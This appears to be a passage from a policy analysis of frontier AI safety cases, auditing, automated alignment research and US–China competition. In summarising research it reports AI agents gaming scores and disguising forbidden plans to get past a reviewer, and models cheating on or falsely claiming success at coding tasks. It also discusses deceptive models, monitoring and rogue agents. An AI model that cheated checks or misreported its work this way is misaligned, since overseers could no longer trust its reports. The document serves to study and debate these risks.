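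Westover considers his two remaining objections less important. The first is that if judgements aren't based on firm principles, regulators can't write a clear standard, and auditors may favour one company over another for reasons unrelated to safety. The second is that the scheme might block progress for too long, so that an adversary builds powerful AI first or people wait longer for its benefits. The same procedure can be both too lax and too strict if its verdicts have little to do with the actual danger.

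### What would replace the argument

The objection about deployment is strong against the scheme Westover describes but weaker against what the companies have proposed. OpenAI's guidelines apply to training runs, and Amodei wants risk assessments whenever a company begins to train a frontier model or use it internally. A safety case can also cover the risk of theft, with "Nobody will be able to steal this model" as a sub-claim. Anthropic's August report already describes how the company protects its models' parameters. An auditor could reject a safety case for poor security alone.

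The objection that safety cases stop development too late is stronger. A company can make its case before training, and even require a wide safety margin, but it would be extrapolating from a weaker model, and Anthropic itself warns that the relevant tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A safety case also gives rivals no reason to slow down.

A defender can reply to the second objection that if nobody can make a compelling case for a dangerous model, an honest auditor will reject every case, and the scheme will become the slowdown that Westover wants. Westover answers that auditors under pressure won't be that honest. The disagreement is then about the auditor's independence rather than the form of the argument.

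Companies will also keep making these decisions whether or not anyone writes down the reasons. Without a structured argument, the choice to train a larger model rests on the private impressions of a few executives, which commercial pressure can influence just as strongly as it influences a written argument. Fixed rules, such as the limits on computing power that Westover favours for now, avoid the need to judge every model, but somebody still has to assess risk to choose the limit and decide when to lift it. Westover accepts this. He supports developing a science of risk assessment, and says that ideally a competent organisation would weigh all the considerations together at every point.

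One advantage of the written argument over a fixed limit is that people can find the flaws in it. Readers know that Anthropic considers its safeguards only somewhat likely to contain the worst kind of misalignment, for example, because the company had to break its conclusion into claims and state its confidence in each. At the present state of the science, a safety case is better at revealing reasons to stop than at proving that a company may continue, because a single unsupported claim makes a refusal easy to defend, while an approval needs every claim to hold and nothing to have been forgotten. Anthropic includes a version of this last requirement, "Threat modeling is sufficient", among its eight claims, and it is about the hardest to support with evidence.

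### Who judges the case

At OpenAI, the people who decide also answer for the consequences of delay. The company's leadership can reject its internal advisory group's recommendations, although OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives a board committee oversight of the result. The November account says only that decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. This arrangement can distort the outcome even if everyone is honest, because a leader who knows how a delay would harm the company will tend to favor the reassuring reading of ambiguous evidence. OpenAI effectively concedes this pressure when it cites the competitive harm from its own September pause as a reason for common standards.

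Paul Christiano, a member of the committee, said in public lectures that the risk of an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he adds that the risk remains exceptionally high even with realistic policies. He was speaking for himself, and the lectures don't show how the committee has used its position. But they make it hard to argue that the company's reasoning has persuaded everyone who oversees OpenAI's safety decisions.

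Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment of its own model family. This may help find errors, but it does not count as independent. METR then reviewed the misalignment section from outside. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review "relatively lightweight" and say that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR says that it changed none of its conclusions. Reviewers in this position can judge whether the claims follow from the evidence that the company describes, but not whether the company described the right evidence. METR published its review four weeks after Anthropic released Opus 5.5, so the published review could not have informed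 that release.

Embedded evaluators are meant to close the gap in access. They are outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's, so they could read the training records or ask an engineer why a result is missing. Anthropic committed to the idea in September, and Amodei wrote in November that the work had begun. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed their terms before Anthropic announced the new arrangements, and they expect different terms in future. Access alone won't settle who may publish the findings, or what happens when an evaluator thinks a training run should stop and the company disagrees.

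Auditors may also have a financial incentive to approve unsafe systems. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl criticises proposals to let AI developers choose among licensed private auditors. He points to the credit rating agencies, which banks paid to rate bundles of loans before the 2008 crash. If one agency refused the top rating, the banks took their business to a more compliant competitor. The agencies had government approval, and the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened their survival. An AI auditor would face the same incentives if its clients could dismiss it, and a catastrophe might leave no opportunity to penalise it. Public funding, or a regulator that assigns auditors, would remove the worst of these incentives, though a regulator can also come under political pressure.

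Outside raters don't depend on the companies, but they lack inside access. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index asks a panel of experts to grade developers, chiefly on what the companies have made public. Graders can show that one company has published a better policy than another, or notice that a threshold has no number attached, as the institute did with Anthropic's in its summer 2026 edition, but they can't find out whether a monitor works. A top grade would mean that a company follows the best known practice, which may still be inadequate.

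Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, thinks the discussion of auditing has started too early. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that companies' claims about loss of control are too vague for anyone to verify or refute. She wants outsiders to work more like ordinary scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk, looking for evidence inside the companies and publishing as much of it as they can. Other laboratories could then try to repeat the results, and scientists who gain nothing from faster progress could draw their own conclusions. Publication would also expose weak evaluators, since readers who see only an overall verdict cannot tell a thorough investigation from a friendly one. She admits that her own team's report on the attack fell short of this, because it described the methods but left out the prompts and code.

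Her proposal answers part of Westover's complaint about unprincipled judgement, because a judgement is harder to distort when everyone can see the evidence for it. But it will take time, and the companies are already writing their safety cases. According to Mowshowitz, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. If this body sets the requirements for safety cases, the companies that must meet them will have founded it.

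## Whether safety research needs more capable models

Every claim in a safety case depends on research into how AI models behave, and much of that research is still early. Amodei and Pachocki have each argued that this research can't mature separately from the models. Amodei thinks researchers need capable models to study, and Pachocki points out that advances in safety have tended to come with advances in capability. If they are right, scaling supplies part of the understanding that critics want developers to have before they scale further.

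### The argument that scaling produces understanding

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The failures that could do the most harm, such as sustained deception or large groups of agents working together against their instructions, appear only in models capable enough to produce them.
2. Researchers can't study a failure properly until they have a model that shows it.
3. Developers therefore have to build very capable models to learn how to make them safe.

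Amodei relies on both premises when he compares alignment research on 2023 models to studying human psychology by studying bacteria. The events of 2026 support the first premise. GPT-4 could not have run a message board for 1,200 agents, and researchers can learn little about evaluation awareness from a model that never notices it is being tested. Interpretability research may also need capable models. Nanda's team could not reproduce Claude's arithmetic result on a weaker model, though the team may have made a mistake.

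The second premise is weaker, because researchers can plant a fault in a model instead of waiting for it to arise. Some remedies also carry over from small models to larger ones. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes training methods that were developed on models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters, which is small by frontier standards, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But researchers can only plant faults they have thought of. Even Cotra, who has worked on these risks for years, called her essay on the agents' behaviour *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

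Pachocki argues from history, writing that concrete progress on alignment and monitoring has been "very intertwined with general AI progress". His first example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which was key to training the early AI assistants. In this method, people compare pairs of the assistant's answers, a separate model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and training rewards the assistant for answers that score well. His second example is chain-of-thought monitoring, which became possible only when reasoning models began to write out their thinking.

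These examples show that safety and capability have advanced together, but not that they had to. Companies had a commercial reason to develop training on human feedback, since it turned text predictors into products, and nobody knows what safety researchers would have found with the same resources and no product to build. Gains in capability can also weaken safety methods. Reasoning models gave monitors written reasoning to check, but further gains are now making that reasoning less reliable. If one generation of models makes a safety method possible and a later one weakens it, developers have limited time to learn from the method, which is a reason to do so before scaling further.

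### Studying the models that already exist

Amodei now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, safety research now lacks time, people and computing power rather than suitable models. The argument that safety research needs capable models, which supported building them in 2023, would now support studying the ones that already exist. Amodei accepts this and uses it in his case for slowing down.

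Researchers still have plenty to study. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack did not establish how training had produced the agents' behaviour, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra about a week after the investigators published their report. Findings also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's reassuring finding that models control their written reasoning poorly held for six months.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each new generation of models shows 20 new kinds of failure, and that four research teams each take three months to understand one. If a new generation arrives every six months, the teams will understand eight of its failures before the next arrives, and each generation will add 12 unexplained failures. The teams would understand all 20 if generations arrived every 15 months. The argument that scaling produces understanding is compatible with both schedules, because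 it shows only that developers must eventually build a more capable model.

Supporters of further scaling can reply that researchers learn only about current failures from current models. A much more capable system may fail in ways that no existing model does, so researchers will eventually learn less from each extra month spent on the old models. That is probably true, and it is a fair objection to stopping permanently. It supports scaling in small steps with a period of study after each, because a large jump could produce a failure that does its damage before anyone can study it.

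A company that wanted a new model mainly to study it could also train it, keep it contained and let safety researchers use it first. Anthropic is trying a modest version of this. It will keep each new frontier model out of capability research for 14 days, which gives people time to examine it, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

### What automated researchers have done

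Pachocki also wants more capable models because they could do safety research themselves. The first priority he lists for OpenAI in his essay is to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on the alignment problem.

Chen and colleagues tested part of this plan at Anthropic and published the results in August 2026. They chose ten alignment failures that public tests can already measure, including deception, power seeking, giving in to users' mistaken beliefs, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a training method that would reduce it.

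An agent first read a survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of methods tried so far. It wrote a short paper describing a new method, and a monitor checked the code against the paper and the rules. The agent then trained a small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours. They could not see the test questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

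For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method had achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test with a maximum of 1 had therefore closed half the gap. The researchers combined the results of three to five such tests by taking their geometric mean, so a method that did very well on two tests but scored zero on a third would score zero overall.

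On all ten failures, models treated with the leading method did better than the untreated model on a test the agents had never worked towards. The variety of tests mattered, because the improvement didn't carry over when agents worked towards only one.

The team also asked 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

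Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because each person submitted one idea and could not revise it after seeing results, whereas the agents' best method was picked from roughly 150 attempts. Some of those attempts would have scored well by luck. If 150 equally good methods each had a random error with a standard deviation of two points, the top one would score about five points too high on average. The human ideas were also weak on three of the seven failures, where none both preserved the model's abilities and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at frontier companies might have done better with more time and stronger incentives.

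The team confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, and excluded those attempts from its results. In most of them, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. Some agents disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer, but none of those plans reached the top three on a leaderboard. Chen and colleagues caution that these agents were not trying hard to evade detection.

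A smaller experiment came closer to the real plan. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had received only some of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the corrected model scored 65% on an automated behavioural audit, while the version Anthropic released scored 72%. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. But Sonnet 5 had been working to improve that same audit score, which covers only the ten chosen failures. The team also did not check whether any of the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which Pachocki says can distort a model's good habits.

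In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a group led by researchers at Princeton University (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents a harder assignment, which was to investigate the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data differ from a model's training data. The agents got six days, $3,000 for running the AI model and additional money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

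They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, but they failed at deciding what to investigate and when to change direction. On the persona question, the agent had planned 36 to 48 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. When AI reviewers pointed out basic flaws, the agents added caveats and carried on with the same approach. Each agent spent less than half of its budget for AI use.

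Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that two papers are a small sample and that the graders knew an AI had written the submissions. Graders from both original papers had also helped to write the study, which is awkward. But the verdicts were clear, and a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways. The group had not assumed that AI would do badly at everything, although it was too pessimistic about engineering. Nine of the 11 members who answered a question about engineering had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

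Both studies relied mainly on Claude Opus 4.8, so the difference in results probably has more to do with the task than the model. The agents searched faster and more cheaply than people could when they had a number to improve, but they did poorly when they had to judge for themselves what would count as a good answer. Developers have released stronger models since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them. So far, the evidence supports using AI to reduce known, measurable failures, but not relying on it for a theory of generalisation, which is what Pachocki most wants help with.

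### Who can check the work

A better model might close that gap but create a different problem, called the circularity objection. The research is meant to establish whether an AI system is aligned. People can rely on its findings if they can check them or already have good reason to trust the system that produced them. But when that system's alignment is in question, trusting it assumes part of what the research was meant to show. People must therefore be able to check the research, which gets harder as it moves beyond what they could have done themselves.

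*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes and criticises the usual plan for using AI to align more capable models. Developers begin with a model that they believe is not covertly pursuing its own aims. It helps them align and assess a slightly more capable model, which helps with the next, and so on. Every step relies on a correct assessment. If each assessment has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that ten in a row are right is only about 60%. In reality the errors would not be independent, because a deceptive model that passed one assessment would help carry out the next.

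Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that the plan could fail even if no model tries to deceive anyone. Some research tasks, such as writing code for an experiment, have clear standards of success, but others depend on judgement, such as deciding what a set of honesty tests implies about how an AI would behave with real power. People can make consistent errors when judging the second kind of task, and training a model to win their approval teaches it to make the mistakes they don't notice. If a reviewer catches 90% of arithmetic slips but only 10% of bad assumptions, work that starts with 100 of each will still contain 10 slips and 90 bad assumptions after review.

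They add that AI systems make mistakes people wouldn't expect. A research agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Copies of one model also share their weaknesses, so a thousand AI-written papers could contain the same mistake and appear to confirm one another. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but an error in alignment research might not be exposed until a dangerous system is released.

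One reply is that checking an answer is often much easier than producing it. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 takes a while, but confirming that 89 × 97 gives the right answer takes only a moment, even if the person who supplied the factors is dishonest. A few kinds of alignment work are like this. If an AI finds a prompt that makes another model misbehave, anyone can run the prompt to check. A computer can verify a formal proof, although people still have to decide whether the theorem is useful for understanding a real model.

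The reply also holds fairly well for experiments. Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that much alignment research looks like normal science, which humanity has a good record of evaluating. Other researchers can repeat an experiment or try a proposed training method on a different model. He is less hopeful about conceptual work, where people evaluate arguments mainly by thinking about them, but he expects automated experiments to help a great deal with automating the rest of alignment research.

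The argument is weakest for the judgement a company must make before it scales further: whether all the evidence together shows that the next model is safe enough. If an AI reports a fault in its successor, people can try to reproduce it, but if it reports that it searched thoroughly and found nothing, they have to trust the search. Chen and colleagues' method has a related limit, because agents have no score to improve when nobody has built a test for a failure.

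Companies could use AI to check AI, and Kirgis and colleagues' experiments give this idea some support. The final AI reviews identified many of the flaws that the human experts found, though they buried the serious ones among minor complaints. But both papers under review were bad, so the experiments can't show whether the AI reviewers recognise quality or reject almost everything. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its recommendation too much weight. In Anthropic's study, Claude Opus 4.8 also checked code written by other copies of itself. This catches careless cheating but protects poorly against a fault that all the copies share.

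Even easy checks become a burden in large numbers. Scientific American reported that Anthropic's engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did a few years ago. If reviewing code takes one-fourth as long as writing it once did, reviewing eight times as much takes twice as long as the writing used to. Human review has already become the constraint on Anthropic's output, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

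The company also relies on AI for its monitoring. In August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that one system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of them reach a person. An AI selects those 50 as the highest-priority cases.

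Another reply is that developers can start with weaker systems that they understand better. Sonnet 5's work on the early version of Opus 4.8 shows that a weaker model can help correct a stronger one, at least for failures that people can measure. A weaker model is also less able to mislead its supervisors, but it may still be unreliable. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time. People can catch most such errors today because the tasks are easy to check.

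This second reply is hard to reconcile with the case for scaling. If existing models can do the necessary research, safety work doesn't require more capable ones. If they can't, because the remaining problems need a more capable model, developers would have to trust a system they understand less well on the questions people find hardest to check. The best response is to move in small steps, using today's models to build tools that make the next model easier to trust. Bowkis and colleagues discuss two such approaches. Developers could break a hard question into parts that people can judge, although nobody has a good method for recombining the parts when their errors are related. Or they could train a model on research that people can judge and rely on it to behave as well on research they can't. The second approach depends on generalisation, the problem that automated researchers are supposed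 to help solve.

### Whether automation favours capability or safety

A model that can design alignment experiments can also design experiments that make models more capable. A company can't build the first ability without building most of the second, so automating alignment research is also a step towards recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes the end point as a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. The company said that it had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable.

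Automating AI research would threaten safety work because people would have less time to study each generation of models and would understand less of how it was developed. Amodei fears that this automation could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI. In interviews that Lermen (2026) cites, 20 of 25 leading AI researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks.

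In September Anthropic published a measure of how much AI contributes to its research. It rates research tasks from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without any person involved. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By August Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, and it led or collaborated on more than 90%. None of the work had reached AL5. Anthropic derived the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages and says it used its own models to make them.

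According to Lermen, OpenAI's Pachocki predicted an autonomous research intern by late 2026 and a fully automated research system by 2028. In September OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached the first of these goals. It defines a research intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-specified tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

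Neither measure shows how much faster research is going. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time and nothing else changed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.26)). Help with the remaining work could add much more, while the need to check everything could reduce the gain. Surveying employees doesn't settle the question either. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined an Anthropic risk report from February, cites evidence that people answer such surveys unreliably. METR also warned that AI research could accelerate substantially before AI automates all of it, so the absence of any work at AL5 provides only limited reassurance.

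By the same arithmetic, safety research could fall behind. If AI could instantly do 80% of capability research but only 40% of safety research, capability research would go five times as fast and safety research about 1.7 times as fast. Safety research that had been keeping pace would then be moving at a third of the speed needed to keep up.

Those percentages are invented, but there are reasons to expect a difference in that direction. Capability researchers can usually train a model, measure the result and try again. Alignment researchers most want to know whether a powerful model would do something terrible if it had the chance. They can't safely observe that, so they measure substitutes and argue about what the results mean. Chen and colleagues, whose results are among the best evidence for automated alignment research, also worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability.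 Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour to test, but a failure that emerges only after days of work by an agent would take many long runs to observe.

The difference may be smaller than this suggests. Improving a frontier model often requires large, expensive training runs, and coming up with ideas faster doesn't shorten those runs. Capability research also needs the kind of judgement that the agents lacked in Kirgis and colleagues' experiments. The group says it doesn't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research and how much consists of improving well-defined scores. If most of it consists of improving scores, current agents are already well suited to accelerating it.

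A company can decide how much of the new labour to devote to safety. During one week in July, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work, according to Mint. The share was about 12% for AI-driven research. The higher share is mildly encouraging, because the overall share would rise if AI-driven research grew and kept the same balance. A single week may be unrepresentative, and computing power is an imperfect measure of effort, since some safety research needs little of it. Even so, both shares are low enough that they should concern anyone who defends scaling as a source of safety knowledge.

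Pachocki says he doesn't think greatly accelerating AI research is "the right collective action", especially in the short term. He says developers must direct the increasingly automated research towards alignment and monitoring. Lifland doubts a short slowdown will be enough, even with AI helping on safety research.

Directing automated research towards safety also requires somebody to decide which research counts. Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts work on alignment and security, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company itself decides which work is exempt and which is forbidden. An outside evaluator could decide instead, but Pachocki's history suggests that even an honest one would find it difficult. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made models better at doing what people wanted and also helped turn them into a product, so an evaluator could reasonably have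 classed it as either exempt or forbidden.

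## Rivals and defence as reasons to continue

A company might accept that its tests are weak and its models hard to interpret, and still keep scaling. It could argue that less careful rivals would build the same systems anyway, or that people need more capable models to defend against AI that others build. To make either argument, the company has to show only that stopping would be worse than continuing, not that continuing is safe.

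### The race to the top

Besides arguing that someone else would build the technology, Amodei claims that a careful company at the frontier changes how the others behave. His main example is hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom came because of one of its responsible practices. Amodei asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. After a few do, he says, those companies become much more interested in it. He denies that the "race to the top" means hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

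One event in September fits his account. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman soon announced that OpenAI would do the same, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But Altman said that OpenAI had already been discussing pacing for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, so Anthropic may only have sped up something OpenAI was considering.

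Amodei concedes that leading gives a company more influence but also speeds up the field. He adds that the race to the top still works for a company that isn't in the lead, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz objects that the strategy encourages rivals to race to superintelligence too, and he argues from Amodei's own point that Anthropic could try to raise standards from second place.

Settling this would require knowing how much influence a company gains by leading and how much it speeds up everyone else, and nobody has measured either. Amodei says that Anthropic's record validates the strategy, and points to occasions when it gave up revenue or part of its lead. Those sacrifices suggest the company is sincere, but they don't show that the industry is safer than it would have been without Anthropic. Mowshowitz also has a smaller worry about the hiring example. Candidates who want to fit in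 at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever practice they think it values, so rivals could be misled about what matters to recruits.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Competition from rivals was Anthropic's reason for dropping its commitment to pause when its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that, under the Responsible Scaling Policy of February 2026, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

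Amodei gives another reason for avoiding fixed commitments in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that when Anthropic holds itself to a rigid list of safety requirements, 95% of its compliance effort can go to requirements that matter very little, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. That is a good reason to rewrite the list, but it doesn't explain the change to the pause, because a company can revise its safeguards as often as it likes and still promise to stop when they are inadequate.

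The new condition breaks what critics had taken for a binding promise. It also means that if two companies are level, and each will pause only if it has a significant lead, neither will pause, even if both think pausing would be safer. Each can truthfully blame the other. The promise is therefore weakest in a close race, when companies have the strongest motive to skimp on safety. Anthropic tries to solve this with commitments that take effect when its competitors make the same ones, but someone still has to organise those matching commitments.

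OpenAI and Anthropic both voluntarily held back work later in 2026, when neither had a commanding lead, so the title of Transformer's report on the revision, *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), proved premature. The pauses show that a company can still slow down, but because each company chose when to pause and for how long, they are not evidence that one will do so when the need is greatest.

### How far ahead the United States is

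A US law could make every American developer slow down together, but it couldn't bind Chinese developers, which is why most versions of the argument about rivals are about China.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI 2026) judged in April that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, was about eight months behind the frontier. These comparisons may understate the American lead, because they start from public release and American companies often keep their best models in-house for months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* would add about two months for this. An older estimate by the AI Futures Project, in *Why America Wins*, put the lead at only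 three to six months.

The Stanford University report described by Rogelberg (2026), in *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*, compares how well chatbots perform, not when they reached a given level, so it does not necessarily contradict these figures. Two countries' models can have nearly the same score today even if one country reached that score half a year earlier.

People disagree much more about how China has stayed so close. Much of the argument concerns distillation, in which a developer prompts one model and trains another on its answers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that many companies do this legitimately, for instance to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing it to Claude without permission. Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*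 reports that Anthropic's investigation found over 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests a range of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which would mean the companies collected 160 to 400 billion tokens.

ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), another think tank, of how much distillation helps Chinese laboratories catch up. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months if capabilities grow with computing power as they have in the past. IFP estimates that distillation cuts this lead by about six and a half months. ChinaTalk suspects that followers gain even more, because they can also buy training data and practice environments months later at a fraction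 of the price, read about techniques that have already worked, or steal secrets. It calls all of this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that Chinese progress does not depend on access to American models. It accepts that outputs from frontier models give a new model a very strong start in learning to reason, but denies that they are the main source of progress. If so, cutting off the fraudulent accounts would slow China much less than IFP's figure implies. Epoch AI's *Keeping Up with the GPTs* doubts more generally that copying ideas helps a company much. Even a company that could copy a rival's innovations on the day of release might need three months to train a model with them, while the rival kept improving.

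IFP's estimate relies on scarce evidence, including DeepSeek's own distillation experiments, so its figure of six and a half months could be far off. The American companies also gain commercially from measures against copying, and Anthropic argues publicly that distillation and loopholes in the export controls are what keep Chinese developers close. Better evidence may come soon. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says its new protections have cut the data that copiers collect by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. Copying mattered a great deal if the protections hold and Chinese models fall further behind, but it probably didn't if the gap stays at seven months.

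### What the lead can buy

Amodei thinks a Chinese lead would be extremely dangerous. He compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible" by withholding advanced chips and stopping smuggling and unauthorised distillation. That lead then gives American companies room to slow down. Kumari (2026) notes in *AI slow down* that he acknowledges the lead also limits how far they can slow down.

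If China's speed doesn't change, the time the United States can gain for safety work by slowing down, before China catches up, equals its lead, however much it slows. For example, if the United States is seven months ahead and slows to half speed, China catches up after 14 months. In that time, American developers make the progress they would have made in seven months at full speed, so they gain seven months for safety work. If they slow to a quarter of full speed, China catches up after a little over nine months, and the gain is again seven months.

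On these assumptions, a seven-month lead can't provide the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, and he doesn't want to use up the lead anyway. Stopping all forms of drafting might eventually raise it to the 13 or 14 months that ChinaTalk estimates, which would just reach the lower end of his range if the United States used all of it. Lifland, who expects safety to need many years, sees the short lead as a reason to seek an agreement with China now, while Amodei wants to enlarge the lead and use it carefully. Amodei's position is less stable because it depends on either a much longer lead or China slowing down as well.

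However, China might slow down even without an agreement. If its developers depend on American advances, they will have less to copy when American companies hold back. Suppose China slows to three-quarters speed when the United States slows to half. China then needs 28 months to catch up, and the United States gains 14 months instead of seven. Using similar reasoning, ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down and probably keep its lead, though it expects limits on computing power or research methods to reduce that lead. The conclusion depends heavily on how much of China's progress comes from copying.

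Avi Parrack of the research organisation Forethought thinks that measuring the American lead in months misses the country's main advantage, which is computing power. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which he thinks could make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. An American company could therefore use up some of its lead on safety and security, then match the Chinese pace with a fraction of its computing power. Parrack considers ways this could fail, including China pooling its computing power while American companies keep theirs separate. He also warns that thieves could erase the lead overnight by copying an American model, which is a reason to spend time on security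 whatever happens in China.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, raises a more basic objection about what the lead is for. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but says that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances would count for so little. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those. This is a serious problem for anyone who fears both losing the race and losing control, because a country that is first to build a system it can't control doesn't gain the advantage it was racing for.

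### How Beijing responded

Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered the September calls for pacing by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. The Chinese government also said the calls came from a "Cold War playbook". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described them as an attempt to hold back China's AI through technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies".

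Under Amodei's plan, China would coordinate on safety while the United States withholds chips and tries to stay as far ahead as it can. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder what China would get in return. Amodei thinks democracies can safely slow down only with the chip controls in place, so he can't easily offer to drop them.

It is also uncertain whether China would race to build superintelligence if the United States slowed down. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes Chinese policymakers and companies as more focused on efficient models and getting AI into use. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. But Alibaba and DeepSeek talk about building AI with general human-level ability, and Chinese priorities could change if the frontier came within reach.

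After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Amodei welcomed the incident channel. It could help if an AI system escaped human control and one government had to persuade the other that the incident wasn't an attack, but it doesn't limit what anyone builds.

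### Defence against other AI

Pachocki thinks the best reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them for defence. He says AI systems are becoming superhuman at breaking into computers, and somebody will eventually train a capable agent to do harm. Such an agent might go beyond what its operator intended, and might bargain with, trick or blackmail people. Pachocki wants powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new protective measures. In *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, Mowshowitz treats this as the main argument left for scaling.

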